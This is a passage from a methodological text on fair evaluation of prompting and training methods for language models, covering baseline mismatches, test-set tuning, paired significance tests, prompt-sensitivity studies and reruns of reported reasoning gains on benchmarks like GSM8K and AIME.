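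Fu and colleagues attribute more than half of the improvement to their method. This is true for majority voting, where hard exemplars and the restricted vote account for 10.0 of the 15.5 points, but not for greedy decoding. The split is approximate because making the changes in a different order could have divided the total differently.

In their main results, Fu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, including the original eight exemplars. This removes one of the two unrelated edits from the comparison.

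### One baseline with several scores

Papers that compare a new method with hand-written exemplars on code-davinci-002 and GSM8K start from different scores.

| Source | Accuracy (%) | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 63.1 | Original eight exemplars |
| Shum and colleagues | 63.1 | The same score, copied from Wei and colleagues |
| Ye and Durrett | 62.6 | Human-written rationales, averaged over four other exemplar sets |
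| Fu and colleagues | 61.0 | Original eight exemplars with "Let's think step by step" |

Ye and Durrett's baseline uses a different prompt, so there is no reason to expect its score to match Wei and colleagues' result. Fu and colleagues' baseline includes an extra sentence that gained 5 points in their own breakdown, yet the baseline scored 2.1 points below Wei and colleagues' result. Either the sentence did little for this model, or some other difference outweighed its effect.

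*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reran the original eight exemplars and got 61.18%, closer to Fu and colleagues' score than to the original score.

The choice of baseline changes the size of the reported gain. Fu and colleagues' hard exemplars scored 66.6%, which is 5.6 points above their own baseline but only 3.5 points above Wei and colleagues' score. It is safest to rerun the baseline in the same set-up as the new method and report the published score beside it. If the two baseline scores differ by more than noise, researchers need to find the cause before interpreting the gain.

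Rerunning a baseline can also make a comparison unfair, because researchers look harder for mistakes when their own method scores badly than when the baseline does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods' results were worse than they should have been.

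### Tuned methods and untuned prompts

Automate-CoT uses at least 200 labelled questions, which gives it an advantage over the original eight exemplars, which were not tuned. Outperforming them therefore does not show that its search method is good. A fairer comparison would be with the best of several hand-written prompts, chosen using the same labelled questions.

*Least-to-Most Prompting* makes a comparison of this kind between ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and its own method, which has the model split a question into simpler ones and solve them in turn. The researchers first gave each method one simple exemplar. They then built a stronger prompt for their method, with four exemplars from GSM8K training questions, and gave chain-of-thought prompting the same four exemplars with the solutions rewritten in its own format.

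| Prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, original eight exemplars | 61.18 |
| Chain of thought, one exemplar | 60.88 |
| Least-to-most, one exemplar | 62.39 |
| Chain of thought, the four tuned exemplars | 68.61 |

With one exemplar each, least-to-most prompting beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by 1.5 points, or about 20 questions. Replacing the original eight exemplars with better ones raised the chain-of-thought score by 7.4 points. If the researchers had compared their tuned least-to-most prompt only with the original chain-of-thought prompt, most of that gain would have looked like a benefit of least-to-most prompting.

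### Picking the best of many on the test questions

A researcher who tries ten example orders on the test set and reports the best one raises the score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or about 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A competing method tested with only one order will look about 2 points worse on average, even when the two methods are identical. The advantage grows slowly with the number of orders tried, from about 0.6 standard deviations with two orders to 2.5 with a hundred.

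Ye and Durrett's results on GSM8K show how much choosing a prompt by its test score can raise reported accuracy. Their random combinations of rationales averaged 61.8%. The best of 8 combinations, chosen using the test answers, scored 65.1%, and the best of 16 scored 66.0%. Their full search method also scored 66.0%, but without using any test answers. Someone who tried 16 random combinations and reported only the best could have claimed to match it.

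Part of the advantage is real, since choosing among random combinations without the test answers still gave 64.6%. The gap between choosing with and without the test answers was wider in Li and colleagues' search over example orders, where the order chosen on separate questions gained far less than the best order on the test questions.

The same problem affected a well-known claim about emotional prompts, which add remarks such as "This is very important to my career". The original study tested 11 such remarks and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, point out that the original study emphasised the best remark for each case. They calculated from its results that the average remark improved performance by 2.58% across all benchmarks.

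### A protocol

1. Give each method the same number of labelled questions and the same budget of queries and human time for tuning. If one method needs no tuning, spend its share on trying variants of its prompt.
2. Use the same exemplar questions for both methods where possible. Keep the instruction, the labels, the answer phrase, the output limit and the scoring program the same too, unless one of them is part of the method.
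3. Draw several orders and several wordings for each method before looking at any score.
4. Make every choice on validation questions. Run the test questions only after fixing the prompts.
5. Allow both methods the same computation per question. If one votes over 40 samples, so should the other.
6. Score both on the same test questions, save every answer and use a paired test.
7. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst score across the variants, and say how many variants each method tried.
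8. Publish the full prompts, the outputs and the scoring program.

The fifth step also matters for training methods. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal evaluation budgets as one reason many reported gains from reinforcement learning remain unproven.

Developers often do not disclose the instructions behind their models' scores. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) notes this omission in the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in the prompt or in how success is measured can change the conclusion about a model, so a score is hard to interpret without these details.

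### A worked comparison

Suppose methods A and B each answer the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Only B is right on 10% of the questions, and only A is right on 7%, so B leads by 3 percentage points, or about 40 questions. The questions that both methods solve, or both miss, don't affect the lead.

If $p_B$ and $p_A$ are the two shares, the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_B + p_A - (p_B - p_A)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.07 - 0.03^2}{1319}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

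The 3-point lead is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right and wrong answers, supports the same conclusion using the two counts of about 132 and 92. If 60% and 63% were compared without pairing, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the lead would not be significant.

This calculation compares two particular prompts. A claim about the methods also has to allow for the order each one happened to get. If the real differences between orders have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each method uses $m$ random orders, the standard error becomes

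$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}}$$

With $\sigma = 1.4$ points and one order each, the standard error rises to about 2.3 points, and a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. With ten orders each, it falls to about 1.3 points, and the lead is convincing again. The table gives the standard error in points for other cases.

| Real spread between orders | 1 order each | 3 orders each | 10 orders each |
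|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The top row is probably closest to a typical model on GSM8K, where even one example order per method gives a usable comparison. The bottom row is closer to a task like coin flip, where a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better, even with ten orders per method.

Adding test questions does not remove the uncertainty caused by example order. If each method is tested with only one order, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.4 points across orders, the standard error of the difference between two methods stays at 2.0 points or more however long the test is.

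Using different exemplar sets for each method adds further error. If each method gets its own random set, and scores vary across sets with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the standard error is about 2.7 points before counting any effect of order. Giving both methods the same exemplars removes the part of this error that comes from a set being good or bad for both.

### One prompt, the average or the best

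Researchers can compare methods using one fixed prompt for each, their average scores over many prompts, or the best prompt for each. Which method wins may depend on this choice. The compute requirements below assume two methods, ten example orders per method, 1,319 test questions and, for the last row, 500 validation questions.

| Comparison | What it measures | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt each | These two prompts only | 2,638 |
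| Average over ten orders | Performance with an ordinary order, and how much it varies | 26,380 |
| A new random order for every question | Performance with an ordinary order | 2,638 |
| Best of ten on validation questions | Performance after tuning | 12,638 |

A fixed prompt takes little effort to use, is easy for others to repeat, and works well for measuring one system repeatedly over time. However, it may happen to suit one method better than others.

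The average across prompts better supports a general claim about a method because it does not depend on one lucky choice. Measuring it need not take more computation. If every question gets its own random order, a good or bad order affects only one question, and the differences between orders largely cancel out over the test. Mizrahi and colleagues used this approach to estimate the average performance of OpenAI models, drawing a random wording for each question and repeating the whole test 20 times. A single pass gives the average but not the spread or the worst case.

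Comparing methods by their best prompts is right for someone who will tune one prompt and then use it unchanged, because an average across prompts would penalise a method for prompts that nobody would deploy. The comparison is fair only if each method gets the same amount of tuning and the final scores come from questions that were not used in tuning.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers who present a new model and the best prompt for developers who build one application. For a product that handles many tasks, they propose a score that combines the two:

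$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

Suppose method A has a best accuracy of 70% and an average of 60%, while method B has a best of 67% and an average of 65%. A is more accurate with its best prompt, but B has the higher average and the higher combined score (0.657 versus 0.63).

One study tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly with dozens or hundreds of rewordings of each instruction. Rankings depended heavily on the wording. Between the two equivalent wordings whose rankings differed most, one model went from first of 11 to ninth. On a rhyming task, two models reached 74% with their best instruction but averaged 17% and 15% across all instructions.

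Gaps that large are real, but the best scores are probably too high. In the main experiments, each instruction was tested on only 100 questions. If two instructions disagree on 20% of them, the best of 200 equally good instructions would beat their average by nearly 9 points through chance differences on individual questions alone. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new questions. Many of their tasks also ask older models for a single word or label, so the gaps are a poor guide to what to expect in mathematics with written reasoning.

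GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rewordings, and people judged 84% to 90% of them correct. Removing the faulty ones hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the rewordings need little human checking.

### Estimating the whole range at low cost

Testing 100 prompts on every question takes 100 times as many queries as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the same range of scores from a small sample of prompt-question pairs. It works as follows:

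1. Choose pairs at random, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
2. Run the model on those pairs and record whether each answer is right.
3. Fit a formula that gives each prompt $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

4. Use the formula to predict the missing answers, and combine predictions and real answers into a score for each prompt.

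For a prompt of quality 1, the formula gives a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. For a prompt of quality 1.2, the chances are 77% and 14%. More elaborate versions also estimate a prompt's quality from features of its text, which helps when there are few answers per prompt.

Testing many prompts gives a distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for what an inexperienced user might get. On the MMLU test of knowledge, they estimated these percentiles across 100 prompts using two to four times as many queries as it takes to test one. Estimating the median takes fewer queries than estimating the extremes.

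The basic formula assumes that a better prompt is better on every question, so it will fit poorly when a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others. One could treat each order of a set of exemplars as a separate prompt and apply the same method, but it would save much less with only ten orders.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 prompts. The choice of prompt made little difference to scores averaged over the 57 subjects, and Llama 3 70B ranked first with every prompt. Within a single subject, scores typically differed by about 10 points between the best and worst prompts.

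Most of that 10-point range could be item-level noise. A subject has about 246 questions on average. If two prompts disagree on 20% of them, the scores of 100 equally good prompts would span about 10 points. Noise would also explain why the differences mostly disappeared when scores were averaged over subjects, and why, for most models, the best prompts in one subject were not consistently the best in others.

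### Standard prompts in evaluation software

Most published scores come from a fixed prompt. An evaluation harness, such as the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, is software that runs many benchmarks with stored prompts and scoring rules. OLMES, an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, also fixes the exemplars for each task. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tests models on altered versions of GSM8K questions, gave every model eight exemplars with rationales in the same format. Fixed exemplars stop researchers from tuning the prompt for a favourite model and let other teams repeat the test.

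Giving every model the same prompt can still favor some of them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared an English and a Spanish model, each with about a billion parameters, on easy science questions. Standard software labels the parts of the prompt in English even for tasks in other languages. With those labels, the Spanish model trailed by 5.3 points. Spanish labels reduced the gap to 4.0 points, and adding five exemplars, with each model prompted in its own language, reduced it to 1.8.

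The choice of fixed prompt can also change which method scores highest. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of speeding up models that fill in masked words across a text instead of writing from left to right. Published GSM8K scores for one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, differed by up to 9 points even with the same decoding method and settings. In the paper's own tests, the ordinary slow method scored between 71.7% and 77.3% across six common prompts. The table shows how many points two of the faster methods scored above or below the slow one.

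| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM | −0.98 | −1.44 | −1.21 | −0.61 | +0.84 | −2.28 |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | −4.40 | −5.15 | −4.78 | −3.42 | −2.35 | −2.96 |

A test using only the fifth prompt would suggest that Fast-dLLM improves accuracy, although on average it lowers accuracy by about 1 point. dKV-Cache-Decode lowers accuracy with every prompt. A single prompt was therefore enough to detect a loss of several points, but not to tell whether a 1-point difference was a gain or a loss. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, varied much less between nearly identical prompts, so the problem is probably smaller for most language models.

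A sensible compromise is to report the standard prompt's score, for comparison with other papers, together with the average over several prompts.

### Whether reported gains survive reruns

Vaugrante and colleagues retested several simple prompting techniques, including "Let's think step by step" and emotional remarks, on six models from 2022 to 2024. They used 150 carefully checked questions from each of five benchmarks. Almost none of the techniques produced a significant gain. Telling the model to think step by step changed accuracy by 0% on average, whereas the original study reported large improvements. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models but not the others. An extended version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), added two more model families and one more technique and reached the same general conclusion.

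Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, which may explain part of this result. The tests were also not very sensitive. On one mathematics benchmark, prompting for step-by-step thinking raised accuracy by 2.78 percentage points across all six models, or 25 answers out of 900, and the researchers reported this as not statistically significant. They seem to have used an unpaired test. If only 10% of the answers differed between the two prompts, a paired test would have found the gain significant, although six models' answers to the same questions are not fully independent. These techniques used no exemplars, so the result does not show that exemplar effects would disappear too.

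Reruns of training methods give more mixed results. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models that other teams had trained to reason better. They used the same set-up for every model, but chose prompts and decoding settings to suit each one. They averaged ten runs on the small AIME tests and three on MATH. The table gives some of their results in percent, with each starting model above the one trained from it.

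| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker, trained from it | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they reran the evaluations. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gain and OpenThinker's much larger one. OpenThinker was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, while Open-RS and DeepScaleR were trained with reinforcement learning. Careful reruns therefore showed which methods worked, although their reported results had looked equally good.

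The choice of evaluation software can also affect scores. One model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, even though the hardware, decoding settings and seeds were the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and an output limit high enough for the model to finish its answer.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers in 2025 and found that most reported starting scores well below those in other evaluations. In one of the papers, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its score on 500 MATH questions by 21.4 points. The reported starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, suitable sampling settings, more reliable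 answer extraction or a few exemplars could have produced much of the reported improvement without training.

That correction is not conclusive either, because it takes the scores before and after training from different set-ups. A better prompt might have raised the trained model's score as well. Settling the question requires running both models in the same set-up, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual outputs behind each score.
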